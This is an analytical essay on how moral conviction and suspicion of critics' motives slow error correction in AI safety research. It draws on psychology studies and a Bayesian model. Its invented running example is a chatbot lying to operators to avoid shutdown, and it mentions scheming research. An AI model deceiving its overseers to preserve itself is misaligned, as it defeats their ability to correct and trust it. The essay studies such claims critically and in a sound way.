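# How moralized certainty in AI safety advocacy affects the correction of errors

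## Moral conviction, bad faith and how research communities correct errors

AI safety advocacy is the public and private effort to reduce large-scale dangers from artificial intelligence, from technical research to campaigns for a pause in development. Many advocates think that AI systems more capable than humans could kill everyone. Many other people, including many who build or study AI, disagree about the size of the danger or what to do about it. Some advocates see that disagreement as a moral failing, and sometimes as dishonesty. This section examines how that view affects a research community's ability to find and fix its own mistakes.

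Suppose a safety nonprofit reports that a chatbot lied to its operators in 40 of 100 trials after being told they would shut it down. An engineer at an AI company finds a line in the nonprofit's instructions telling the chatbot to reach its goal at any cost. She deletes the line, reruns the test, gets 3 lies in 100 trials and posts the result. A well-known campaigner replies that she owns shares in her employer and will be rich if nobody worries about AI. This may be true, but it has no bearing on whether the line caused most of the lies, and readers who stop there will keep quoting the figure of 40.

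### What the terms mean

A moral conviction is an attitude that its holder experiences as a matter of right and wrong, which is different from holding it strongly. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) contrasts moral convictions with preferences and conventions. People easily tolerate tastes that differ from their own. Conventions apply only within a group, so Americans think it wrong to drive on the left at home but don't object to the British doing it. A moral conviction feels true everywhere to the person who holds it, whatever the law or the authorities say.

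Psychologists typically measure moral conviction by asking people to rate, from 1 to 5, how far their feelings about an issue are connected to their "core moral beliefs or convictions". This approach treats no topic as moral in itself. Two people can hold the same view of abortion, one as a moral conviction and the other as a preference, and the same is presumably true of views about AI.

Moralized certainty is narrower than moral conviction. It means being sure of a claim and treating doubt about it as a moral fault. Someone can be morally convinced that nobody should risk everyone's lives, put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, and welcome an argument that it is really 1%. That person has a moral conviction without moralized certainty. Moral conviction can easily become moralized certainty, though, because people tend to experience their moral convictions as objective facts, and Skitka and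 colleagues expect them to see anyone who disagrees as opposed to the truth. Much of the research they review concerns political issues such as abortion, capital punishment and immigration, and the findings may not apply to forecasts about a technology.

Bad faith is arguing for a position one does not believe, or for a hidden reason, such as money or status. The campaigner in the example uses motive attribution, which means explaining someone's view by what they want instead of by their evidence. This does not show bad faith, because the engineer may own the shares, say so openly and believe every number she posted.

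People in these disputes tend to confuse strong belief, moral belief, rudeness and justified accusations of dishonesty. Strong belief need not be moral. An engineer can be 99% sure that a bridge will hold and still thank the colleague who asks her to redo the calculation. The data also show that moral conviction is distinct from how certain people are of a view and how important it is to them, and Skitka and colleagues note that certainty and importance sometimes predict the opposite behavior. Rudeness is about how something is said, so a rude remark that a researcher didn't read the instructions can still address the experiment, while a polite reminder of who pays her changes the subject.

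Some charges of dishonesty are correct. If the engineer had run her test ten times and posted only the run that suited her employer, readers would need to know. AI companies do have reasons to publish selectively. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI researcher says that claims about how good AI will be had to meet a much lower standard at the company than claims about its downsides. This is one unnamed person's account, but a community that banned all discussion of motives could not follow it up.

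### Four steps of error correction

To correct an error, someone has to notice a mistaken belief or plan and report it, others have to listen, and the belief or plan then has to change. If any of these steps fails, the error persists. Moral framing, the habit of treating a question as one of right and wrong, could help or hurt at each step.

Moral conviction can both help and hinder researchers in noticing errors. A researcher who believes that lives depend on a result has good reason to check it twice, but she may also check unwelcome results harder than welcome ones. Transformer quotes a team of researchers who compared the study of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, with flawed research on ape language fifty years ago. The team thought that most AI safety researchers were sincerely worried and that this worry was a source of bias, because people who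 fear rogue AI may read too much into ambiguous behavior.

Moral conviction can make it easier or harder to speak up, depending on who holds it. Skitka and colleagues review studies in which people with strong moral convictions feel obliged to act on them and keep to them in public against a majority. This helps a critic who has a moral conviction of her own. A junior researcher who only thinks a graph is wrong lacks that motivation, and she risks her standing by saying so if her colleagues treat doubt as a moral fault. Researchers can also fear speaking up for other reasons. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed through drafts for unflattering implications, and that this shaped which projects people would take on. He asked for anonymity because he feared professional retaliation. The pressure he described came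 from the company's concern for its image rather than from moral fervor.

In the invented case, the campaigner's answer impedes correction at the hearing stage. The engineer has noticed the problem and reported it, but the answer gives the audience a reason to ignore her. Moral conviction makes such a reason more welcome, because people keep a greater distance from those who disagree with them on an issue they moralize, even sitting farther away. But a community can also moralize honesty, so that dismissing a sound objection becomes shameful. A critic known to share the group's fears might also get a hearing for the same point about the instructions when an industry engineer could not.

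The last step in correcting an error is making the change. Luttrell and Togans (2021) found that moralized attitudes are more stable over time than others, even after controlling for certainty, importance and knowledge, though the effect seems to vary by topic. This stability is useful when a belief is correct, but it makes mistaken beliefs harder to correct. Neutral referees may not help much, since people with a moral conviction at stake judge a decision mainly by whether they got the outcome they wanted and care less whether the procedure was fair. However, an organization that believes its mistakes could kill people has an unusually strong reason to drop a bad plan quickly. An organization can also change a belief without changing its plans. The nonprofit might concede the engineer's point and keep campaigning exactly as before, which might be right if other evidence supports the campaign.

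### The groups and their ties

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI systems under human control and test existing ones for dangerous behavior. Alignment, the part of the field that tries to make AI act according to human values, grew out of the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. Some researchers work at universities, and many work at nonprofits such as Apollo Research, Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates the most capable models.

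Much of the discussion among AI safety researchers takes place on LessWrong, a web forum of the rationalist community, a loose movement of people who want to reason better. Its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits authors only if they have gained "significant trust" from existing members, even if they work on alignment for a living. Transformer credits both sites with detailed, good-faith exchanges at a speed that academic journals cannot match. Speed matters to people who expect superintelligent AI within years. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. But the forums rely partly on personal trust where other fields use anonymous reviewers, so an attack on someone's motives probably harms that person more than it would in, say, chemistry. Corrections from outsiders also reach the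 community less easily. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has written that some of the claims on LessWrong lead established academics to dismiss the people there as confident amateurs.

Pause campaigners want governments to stop companies from building more capable AI. Until recently there were very few. Foot (2026) reports in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that two people attended the first Pause AI UK protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, and that tens of thousands signed up to the campaign within days in September 2026. Many of the new allies come from other causes. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a call for a walkout on October 20, 2026, lists a nurses' union, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement among its partners. These allies have fewer friends and employers in AI safety to lose by quarreling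 with its researchers.

Effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, has funded much AI safety work. The largest funder close to the movement is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025, according to Transformer, a publication that discloses Coefficient Giving as its own main funder. Other money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, from donor advisers such as Longview Philanthropy, and from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also pays online creators to make videos about AI risk.

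The last group is the safety staff at frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models. They have access to models that outsiders lack. People disagree on moral grounds about whether they should work there at all, and several resignations in 2026 intensified that dispute.

These groups are connected through money, jobs and personal relationships. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders were pledging to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* puts those pledges at about $37.8 billion, based on the company's valuation the following month. That is nearly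 ten times what Coefficient Giving has ever donated. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He led the latest revision of the company's safety policy, which recommends outside review of its safety claims, and he has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies. Transformer reported that it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends or partners in the same office or at one of those companies.

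Ties like these make collaboration easy, but they also make criticism riskier, since the person whose experiment looks weak may be a friend, a future employer or an adviser to one's funder. They also give material to anyone who would rather argue about motives. Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The complaint about money has some support. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, also describes grassroots groups as very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety, though Gates founded such a group and is not a neutral judge. But a shortage of grants is consistent both with Elmore's explanation and with the funder's staff doubting that protests work. Determining which is right would require internal records or someone willing to describe how the decisions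 were made.

Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump accuse alarmist "doomers" of promoting regulation that would favor Anthropic. Anthropic is also the alleged hidden beneficiary in a campaigner's complaint that safety funders are too timid. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, was more careful in The Philadelphia Inquirer. He denied that advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, but saw a real risk that many of them are "too cozy" with those companies to propose measures that would hurt them. He was describing incentives and did not accuse anyone of lying. Some organizations try to prevent such suspicion. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and told Transformer that it has turned down other donations to protect its actual and perceived impartiality.

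### Two rival expectations

One might expect moral framing to silence useful critics. If a group treats doubt as a fault, people with doubts keep them private or leave, and those who speak up are met with accusations instead of answers. Errors then last longer, and the group mistakes silence for agreement. The findings on distance from opponents and on the stability of moralized attitudes give some support to this expectation.

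The rival expectation is that moral framing gives people the courage to dissent and to expose real dishonesty. Reporting a powerful colleague or a generous donor is frightening and usually brings little reward, but a person who sees it as a matter of right and wrong may do it anyway. The relevant findings concern felt obligation and resistance to majorities.

Both expectations could be true, because the courage is mostly found in people who hold the conviction and the silence in people who doubt it. The outcome of a dispute should therefore depend on who spotted the error. Someone with a modest technical doubt and no cause to fight for should tend to stay quiet, while someone who believes that colleagues are doing wrong should tend to speak up. Known cases will make moral courage look more common, and silence rarer, than they are, because people who speak out leave letters, interviews and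 court testimony, while someone who kept quiet about a doubt over a graph usually leaves no record.

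## Experiments on moral conviction and on how people judge an opponent's motives

Experiments give some support to both expectations, since people with stronger moral conviction tend to keep more distance from opponents and to resist majorities more. Research by other psychologists on how people explain their opponents' views helps show why disagreement can turn into suspicion.

### Separating moral conviction from strong opinion

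Besides the question about core moral beliefs, some questionnaires on moral conviction include questions about how much a person's feelings are based on "fundamental questions of right and wrong" or on moral principles. Skitka and colleagues object to studies that instead measure attitude strength, which is how extreme, certain or important an attitude is.

But moral conviction and attitude strength overlap. Among students who opposed torture, Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012), in *Opposing torture*, found that moral conviction correlated 0.47 with certainty and 0.53 with importance, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Researchers therefore use regression, a statistical method that in effect compares people who are equally certain and care equally about an issue but differ in how much they see it as a moral one. If their behavior still differs, moral conviction probably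 has an effect beyond that of certainty and importance.

This adjustment is imperfect. Aramovich and colleagues asked two questions about moral conviction but only one each about certainty and importance, which gave moral conviction an advantage because two questions usually measure something better than one. They reran the analysis with a single question about moral conviction and got equivalent results. But a single question measures certainty only roughly, so some of the apparent effect of moral conviction may be an effect of certainty.

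People who hold a view with moral conviction also tend to see it as objectively true. Skitka and colleagues cite an analysis of 21 issues in which moral conviction had a correlation of 0.50 with seeing one's position as objectively true and 0.44 with thinking that it applies to everyone everywhere. White, working outside Skitka's group, surveyed 460 people for the dissertation *Identifying the antecedents of moral conviction* and found support for the link with objectivity but only equivocal support for the link with universality. Objectivity matters more in a dispute about AI. A forecast that AI will kill everyone is a factual claim, and its believers are right to treat it as one, but their moral conviction may make it seem better established than the evidence allows.

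### Distance from people who disagree

In an experiment that Skitka, Bauman and Sargis published in 2005, students came to a laboratory expecting to get to know another student. The experimenter told each participant, as supposed inside information, that the other student was strongly pro-choice on abortion. In the next room the participant found a chair with a bag and a jacket on it, but no student. The experimenter acted surprised, asked the participant to take a chair from a stack and get settled, and went to look for the other student. When he came back, he measured the distance between the two chairs.

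*Interpersonal Consequences of Moral Judgments about Others* (Bauman and Helzer, 2023) describes a study of how much distance students kept from a pro-choice student. As moral conviction about abortion increased, pro-life students left a larger gap and pro-choice students left a smaller one. These effects held after the researchers controlled for attitude strength, which they had measured in class at the start of the semester. Wright and colleagues replicated the result in 2008 and saw similar effects with a pro-life student and with other issues.

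Moral conviction drew people toward their allies as well as away from their opponents. A research community that sorted itself this way would hear fewer objections even if nobody silenced critics. In surveys from the same series, people with stronger moral convictions were less comfortable having an opponent not only as a friend but also as a coworker, shopkeeper or doctor. Skitka and colleagues report this preference for distance in both the United States and China.

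The 2005 series also included discussion groups. In groups whose members disagreed, stronger moral conviction was associated with less good will, less cooperation, and more trouble devising a procedure to settle the disagreement. Trouble agreeing on a procedure could hinder research, where rivals often make progress by agreeing on a test in advance. In the invented chatbot case, the engineer and the nonprofit could agree to rerun the trials with neutral instructions and publish the results, whatever they were.

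People may be dissatisfied with an outcome even if they agreed to the procedure. Bauman and Skitka had a group divide a donation to a charity whose aims either matched or conflicted with each participant's position on abortion, and gave only some participants a say. Participants thought it fairer to have a say, but those with a strong moral conviction judged the fairness of the final decision only by whether the charity shared their position. In another study, people who were convinced of a defendant's guilt thought his death equally fair whether he died after a proper trial or was killed by a vigilante. Unlike disputes over abortion or a killing, the chatbot dispute can be tested again. A rerun yields new evidence as well as a verdict, so the losing side has more reason to accept the result.

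Moral conviction also makes compromise harder. Delton and colleagues had people play bargaining games that mimicked political negotiation. Those who held their positions with moral conviction bargained more aggressively against a player they thought disagreed with them.

In 2017, Bizumic and colleagues found no relation between moral conviction and prejudice, though Skitka and colleagues point out that the study did not account for whether participants agreed with the people they were judging. Another study found that the link between moral conviction and intolerance was weaker when people were in a mindful state and stronger when a mental task occupied their attention. This suggests that intolerance is a quick, automatic reaction that people can partly override. If so, a slow exchange of long written replies might do less damage than an argument on social media between the same two people.

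### Standing against a majority

Aramovich and colleagues recruited 170 introductory psychology students who had said they opposed harsh interrogation of terrorism suspects, such as waterboarding and sleep deprivation. Each student sat at a computer and expected to meet four others online before a face-to-face discussion. The program displayed the opinions of four fictional participants about ten seconds apart and always asked the real student to answer last. In one version, all four supported torture, two of them strongly. In the other, one of the four slightly opposed it. After answering in front of the group, the student logged off and answered again in private. The researchers excluded seven students from the analysis because they suspected a trick.

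Before the session, the remaining 163 students averaged −2.28 on a scale from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support). In front of the group they averaged −0.20, close to neutral. Eighty percent expressed less opposition than before, 17% held their position and 2% became more opposed. Their private answers averaged −0.23, so they had not just been polite.

Students with a stronger moral conviction against torture held more firmly to their dissent from the majority. Each extra point of conviction, on a scale from 1 to 5, was associated with 0.32 points less movement toward the majority. The association held in public and in private, after controls for certainty, importance, religious conviction and the student's original position.

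Moral conviction had a small effect, explaining 2% of the variation in what students told the group beyond what the other measures explained. Having an ally mattered more. Students who saw one other person slightly oppose torture moved 0.86 points less than those who faced a unanimous group, and it would take almost three points of moral conviction to make the same difference. Conviction helped students resist the group about equally with or without an ally. Anyone who wants more dissent in a research group may therefore get further by making sure that the first doubter is not alone than by hoping for people of strong principle. The finding about allies is also firmer, because the researchers assigned the ally at random. They only measured moral conviction, so they cannot rule out that some other trait made the convinced students stubborn.

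The students with weak convictions matter at least as much to error correction. They told the group that they were less opposed to torture, and said the same when they thought nobody was watching. A junior researcher with a small technical doubt about a popular result is in a similar position, and she may lose the doubt rather than just keep it to herself. If she does, promising her anonymity later won't recover the objection. Aramovich and colleagues suggest this could spread because people who go along with a majority make the agreement look wider than it is, and the apparent consensus then persuades others. They argue that people with strong moral convictions slow the process by keeping the minority view in the discussion.

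The students who held out would do so whether or not the minority view was right. The experiment does not distinguish a brave dissenter from someone who refuses to learn from four well-informed colleagues, and most readers will admire these students because they too oppose torture. If the lone holdout were defending a faulty experiment, the same firmness would keep the error from being corrected.

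Earlier evidence about speaking up is also weaker than it may seem. Hornsey and colleagues told students that most of their university agreed or disagreed with them on a social issue. Students with strong moral convictions expressed a stronger intention to speak out when they thought they were in the minority, but in the 2007 study this effect did not extend to their behavior. The torture experiment went further by recording answers that students believed their peers could see, although they gave these answers by computer to strangers who had no power over their careers.

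Morgan conducted three studies, which concerned a strike by graduate assistants, a drive to unionize faculty and a plan for compulsory graduation tests. In all three, people with stronger moral convictions were more willing to act because they felt obliged to. A belief that their action would make a difference did not explain the link. This sense of obligation would be useful in someone who reports a mistake to an organization that rarely listens, but it could also keep a campaigner going long after the evidence contradicted the campaign's claims.

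### From disagreement to suspicion

*Toward a psychology of attitude conflict* (Minson and Dorison, 2022) reviews research on disagreements in which the parties cannot tolerate each other's positions. People in these disagreements commonly draw negative conclusions about the other side and dislike the prospect of dealing with them. Research on motives is about the negative conclusions, and the chair experiment is about the dislike. Minson and Dorison propose that a disagreement is more likely to become this kind of conflict when people think that the outcome is very important, that the parties depend on each other, and that the evidence heavily favors one side.

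The dispute over AI risk fits this description closely. Someone who expects extinction thinks that the outcome could hardly matter more and that one careless company could kill everybody, including people who never agreed to the risk. If they also find the evidence overwhelming, they may struggle to see how an informed and honest person could disagree. An engineer who thinks the danger is invented may find the evidence just as one-sided in the other direction. The model predicts hostility in such a dispute even if everyone is sincere.

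Reeder and colleagues studied how Americans explained each other's views of the Iraq war in 2005. According to the summary in *Are people who disagree with you inherently evil?*, opponents of the war saw more selfish motives behind it than supporters did, and a similar bias appeared when people rated the motives of ordinary citizens. Overcoming Bias' *None Evil or All Evil?* reports that both camps thought people who agreed with them acted on principle and people who disagreed acted out of narrow self-interest. The two camps could not both be right that the other was more selfish. This is the study's best evidence of bias, since the researchers could not check anyone's real motives.

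The same team found the pattern on other issues, including abortion and gay marriage, but mainly among people who were highly involved in the issue. The finding therefore applies less to the general public, but it is more worrying for AI safety, where many of the people arguing have built careers on their answer. Fear may add to the problem. *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias* surveyed Republicans and Democrats and found that people who felt more threatened rated the other party's motives more harshly, while their ratings of their own party did not vary with threat. Believing that a rival's product could end human life is highly threatening, and an AI company's staff may also feel threatened by campaigners who want to shut their employer down.

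Kennedy and Pronin (2008), in *When disagreement gets ugly*, describe how suspicion can escalate conflict in a "bias-perception conflict spiral". People see those who disagree with them as biased and so respond more combatively. That response makes them look biased and less deserving of cooperation, so the other side fights back. Kennedy and Pronin tested part of this process by leading people to see an adversary as biased, and those people responded more aggressively. This is better evidence that perceived bias causes aggression than a correlation between the two would be.

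In the chatbot case, the campaigner decides that the engineer's shares have biased her judgment and says so in public. She concludes that he cares about headlines and not experiments, and she stops sending him her data. Each now has more evidence of the other's bias, though neither has looked at the instructions again. Believing that the other person is biased is enough to start the spiral, even if nobody alleges bad faith.

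People on both sides will also find it hard to see their own bias. Pronin's *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* reviews evidence that people recognize bias in others, and even overestimate it, but tend to miss it in themselves. One reason is that they check for bias by looking inward, and they find nothing because it mostly works outside awareness. An honest researcher's report that funding has not affected her work is therefore weak evidence, even if she has looked inward carefully, and so is an honest campaigner's report that fear has not affected his.

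Moral disagreement adds to the problem because people treat it as evidence about an opponent's character. Bauman and Helzer suggest that people think moral questions have clear rules that everyone knows, so the easiest explanation for breaking one is that something is wrong with the person who broke it. In one study they cite, participants judged that someone who would throw a dying man off a lifeboat to save everyone else aboard had less integrity than someone who would not, even though on average they called throwing him off the more moral choice. People may likewise doubt the integrity of someone who takes a job at an AI company after carefully weighing the benefits and harms, even if they find no fault in the reasoning.

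The kind of fault people see in someone also affects the conversation that follows. Menegatti and colleagues led participants to think of a conversation partner as immoral, unsociable or incompetent. Participants who thought their partner was immoral copied the partner's movements less and had a more closed posture, and observers rated their conversations as less smooth. Calling a critic dishonest may therefore harm later exchanges more than calling her work careless.

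Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002) found that people took criticism of their own group better from a fellow member than from an outsider, largely because they thought a member's criticism was meant to be constructive. People have some reason to listen more to insiders, who usually know the group better and have less to gain from its failure. This is a good reason when the criticism is a matter of judgment, such as a complaint that the group has its priorities wrong, but not when anyone can check the criticism by deleting a line and running the test again.

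### Communities that moralize reason

Rationalists might expect to avoid much of this because they try to follow the evidence. In *Moralized Rationality*, Ståhl, Zaal and Skitka (2016) studied people who consider it morally virtuous to rely on logic and evidence and a vice not to. In eight studies, they developed a questionnaire to measure this attitude and showed that it is stable over time and distinct from how much people personally value being rational. People who scored higher were less likely to hold common beliefs that lack scientific support. They also had more moralized reactions to people who form beliefs irrationally, including a greater desire to see them punished.

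This attitude should make a community ashamed to ignore the engineer's rerun, but it can also easily lead to moralized certainty. Suppose a member thinks the case for catastrophic risk from AI is plainly correct. To that member, anyone who rejects it must be reasoning badly, and bad reasoning is a vice. The member then judges the doubter morally without ever deciding that doubt itself is wrong. How often this happens among rationalists is unknown, because the studies examine differences between individuals and not the behavior of communities.

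People also disagree about whether evidence should always decide what one believes. In three studies, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2021) asked participants about everyday situations in which evidence and morality favored different beliefs, such as whether to believe that a friend is guilty of a crime. Many participants thought moral considerations could justify a belief the evidence did not support. They required less evidence for beliefs they considered morally good than for ones they considered morally risky, and sometimes thought a person ought to believe something despite poor evidence.

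If AI safety researchers share this intuition, they may scrutinize a weak study less closely when it points to danger, because believing it seems responsible. Treating a dangerous model as safe could kill many people, while treating a safe model as dangerous might cost a company some revenue, so it makes sense to demand stronger evidence before releasing a model. This justifies acting more cautiously, but not raising the estimate of the risk. Someone can act on a 5% chance of disaster and still report it as 5%. The problem arises when the importance of caution raises the estimate itself, and people who try to bring it back down appear reckless.

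Neither study shows that people who moralize reason are immune to this. The two attitudes conflict in principle, since one condemns belief without evidence and the other sometimes excuses it. But a person might apply the strict one to opponents and the lenient one to friends, and the bias that Pronin describes would make it hard for them to notice the inconsistency.

### How attitudes gain and lose moral force

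Psychologists know more about how an attitude becomes moral than about how it stops being moral. Emotion plays a large part in the first process. Wisneski and Skitka showed people disgusting photographs, some related to abortion and some not, and then asked about their moral conviction about abortion. Conviction rose only when the photographs were related to abortion and stayed on the screen long enough for people to recognize them. Disgust, rather than judgments about harm, explained the rise.

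Feinberg and colleagues got different results with meat, which fewer Americans see as a moral issue to begin with. In two of their studies, people watched videos of animal suffering over seven sessions. Moral conviction grew as viewers felt more disgust and guilt, recognized more harm and connected meat with moral beliefs they already held. Some viewers reacted against the message and moralized the issue less. AI campaigns that rely on frightening videos might also make some people committed supporters and put others off, but neither experiment tested that.

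In this research, demoralization means the loss of moral conviction about an issue, not low morale. Skitka and colleagues describe it as largely unexplored, and they draw on studies of a slightly different question, how to change the minds of people with moral convictions. The evidence on whether such people are harder to persuade is mixed, and much seems to depend on the argument. Practical arguments about costs and benefits tend to fail. Arguments based on moral rules do better, as do messages that arouse anger or disgust about the person's current position. There are also hints that moral convictions weaken when they conflict with people's financial interests.

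This suggests that the engineer might get further by appealing to the nonprofit's duty to tell the public the truth than by warning that the figure of 40 could embarrass it. But an appeal to duty also moves the discussion from the experiment to the nonprofit's honesty, which could easily start the spiral that Kennedy and Pronin describe. Skitka and colleagues think that calming people's emotions may help to remove the moral conviction from an attitude, and that especially emotional messages are likely to backfire and produce a moral conviction in the opposite direction. People can also change their minds without losing a moral conviction. The nonprofit's staff could go on believing that deceiving the public about AI is deeply wrong, and correct the figure for that reason.

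### How far the experiments reach

Most participants in these studies were students or members of the public, and Skitka and colleagues list as an open question whether moral conviction works the same way outside politics. Some studies have covered technology, including a survey about genetically modified food, but a professional who tests chatbots differs from a student with an opinion about torture. She knows the subject, she will meet her critics again, and her job may depend on the answer. Her expertise might make her more open to a technical correction, but it might not, since highly involved people attributed the worst motives to their opponents.

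Several of these studies also share researchers. Skitka worked on the chair experiment, the torture study, the rationality questionnaire and the main review. Bauman worked on the chair experiment and the chapter that describes it, and Pronin worked on the conflict spiral and the research on people's blindness to their own bias. This overlap does not make the results wrong, and Wright's group replicated the chair experiment, but fewer independent teams have tested the ideas than one would expect from the number of publications. White's equivocal result on universality is a reason to want more independent tests.

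Many of the experiments lasted an hour or less and involved people who had never met. The longitudinal studies by Luttrell and Togans ran longer, but they tracked people's attitudes, not their working relationships. Colleagues who have known each other for years may forgive a sharp remark that would end a conversation between strangers, or they may have old grievances that make it worse. On issues like abortion, there is also no agreed error to correct. The studies record where people sit, whom they blame and when they give in to a group, but not whether anyone found and fixed a factual mistake. Experiments on dissent in working groups come closer to measuring that.

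## How suspicion of a critic weakens the critic's evidence: a worked model

The research on political opponents found that people readily infer bad motives from disagreement. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how this affects the weight of a critic's evidence. Under this rule, a critic's report counts against a claim only if the critic would be more likely to make it when the claim is false than when it is true. A critic who would say the same thing either way therefore provides no evidence.

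Suppose a safety nonprofit thinks a claim about a chatbot is 80% likely to be true, and several critics test the claim and report for or against it. An honest critic is right four times out of five, so she reports against the claim with probability 0.2 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false. A bad-faith critic always reports against it.

### Three ways to hear the same reports

Of 100 such claims, 80 would be true and 20 false. An honest critic would reject 16 of the true ones and 16 of the false ones. A claim she rejects is as likely to be true as false, so her report lowers the nonprofit's confidence in the claim from 80% to 50%. A second honest critic, working independently, would reject 3.2 of those 16 true claims and 12.8 of the 16 false ones. Of the 16 claims both critics reject, 3.2 are true, so the nonprofit's confidence falls to 20%. A third such report lowers it to 6%.

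Now suppose the nonprofit suspects that the critics share a hidden motive, such as protecting the value of AI companies. It thinks they are equally likely to be all honest or all acting in bad faith. Out of 200 claims, 100 would then face honest critics and 100 would face bad-faith ones. The first honest critic rejects 16 true and 16 false claims, as before, while the first bad-faith critic rejects all 100, of which 80 are true. Of the 132 rejected claims, 96 are true, so the nonprofit's belief in the claim falls only to 73%. Its suspicion of the critics rises from 50% to 76%, because 100 of the 132 rejected claims faced a bad-faith critic.

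After two reports, 83.2 of the remaining 116 claims are true (72%), and suspicion reaches 86%. After three, 80.64 of the remaining 110.88 are true (73%), and suspicion reaches 90%. The third report slightly raises belief in the claim it attacks. Three honest critics would rarely all reject a true claim and would often disagree, so a shared motive seems more likely with each report that agrees with the others.

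The nonprofit could instead judge each critic's honesty separately, still giving each a 50% chance of being honest. A report against the claim then has probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6 if the claim is true, and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9 if it is false. Starting from 80 true and 20 false claims, one report leaves 48 true and 18 false (73% true), two leave 28.8 and 16.2 (64%), and three leave 17.28 and 14.58 (54%). Suspicion of each critic also falls, from 76% after one report to 71% after three, because critics with separate motives corroborate one another.

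| Reports against the claim | Belief if critics are known to be honest | Belief if each is judged separately | Belief if they are judged as a bloc | Suspicion of the bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 73% | 73% | 76% |
| 2 | 20% | 64% | 72% | 86% |
| 3 | 6% | 54% | 73% | 90% |
| 5 | under 1% | 35% | 75% | 94% |
| 10 | under 1% | 6% | 78% | 98% |

With only three reports, ordinary suspicion accounts for most of the lost evidence, holding belief at 54% instead of 6%. From the fifth report on, most of the loss comes from treating the critics as a bloc. A group that suspects critics individually learns slowly, but ten of them can still persuade it. If it suspects them as a bloc, its belief ends up almost where it began, and more critics only make it surer that they are dishonest. If it then carries a suspicion of 90% into its next dispute with the same people,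 their first report will lower its belief in a new claim only from 80% to 79%.

*Too good to be true*, by Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), describes the same effect in evidence that supports a conclusion. In one example, a laboratory test for whether a Roman pot came from Britain is wrong 30% of the time, and 1% of pots contain an additive that usually makes the test positive wherever they were made. Confidence that the pot is British peaks at five positive results in a row, then falls back toward 50%, because a longer run suggests that the pot contains the additive. Gunn and colleagues also cite a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a defendant went free if all the judges voted for a death sentence.

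Disagreement among the critics can therefore do more to change the nonprofit's mind than unanimity. Suppose two members of the suspected bloc report against the claim and a third reports in favor. In this example, a bad-faith critic would never support the claim, so the third report clears the whole bloc and the first two reports now count in full. The third report thus lowers belief in the claim from 72% to 50%, even though it supports the claim. Real suspicion is rarely so easy to remove, since a clever deceiver might concede a point to look honest. Still, critics who admit what a group got right give it a reason to consider their other points.

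### When discounting is correct

This reasoning is sound if the suspicion is accurate. If half of all such blocs really are dishonest, 73% is the right answer after three reports, and a trusting group that fell to 6% would have let liars talk it out of a belief that was probably true. The reasoning protects a belief equally well whether the belief is true and the critics are lying or it is false and they are honest.

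The key question is whether the suspicion is calibrated, meaning that about half of the critics a group considers 50% likely to be in bad faith really are. If only one bloc in twenty is dishonest, three reports should lower belief in the claim to 30%, but a group that starts with 50% suspicion will be at 73%. Even with a calibrated suspicion of 5%, belief never falls below 30%, however many members of the bloc report against the claim. A small chance that critics are coordinating therefore makes reports beyond the first few almost irrelevant.

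Mistaken suspicion also biases a group in a particular direction. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) analyzes people who follow Bayes' rule but doubt that a source works as described, and shows that their bias depends on how they suspect it works instead. The nonprofit counts a critic's support in full but discounts a critic's opposition. If the critics are in fact honest, one report will on average raise the nonprofit's belief from 80% to 87%, whereas a trusting group's average would stay at 80%.

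If the nonprofit suspected that the critics were careless and that their reports might be no better than coin flips, its beliefs would instead tend to drift toward whatever it already strongly favored. Noor and Yang give the example of a student who is confident in her research and gets unfavorable feedback from her adviser. The feedback lowers her trust in the adviser, so she discounts it. They also cite an experiment by Hu in which 95% of subjects behaved as though they did not fully trust the process that produced their information. Incomplete trust therefore seems to be normal, and it need not involve a belief about hidden motives.

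### Evidence that needs no trust

In the invented chatbot dispute, the nonprofit can itself repeat the engineer's rerun. The chatbot will behave the same way whether or not she owns shares, so her shares are no reason to discount the result.

Suppose the nonprofit is 73% confident in the claim after hearing three reports from the suspected bloc. It then runs its own test, which is as accurate as an honest critic, and the result goes against the claim. Its confidence drops to 40%, and a second such result lowers it to 14%. Its suspicion of the critics also falls, from 90% to 79% and then 71%, because it now has its own evidence that they were right.

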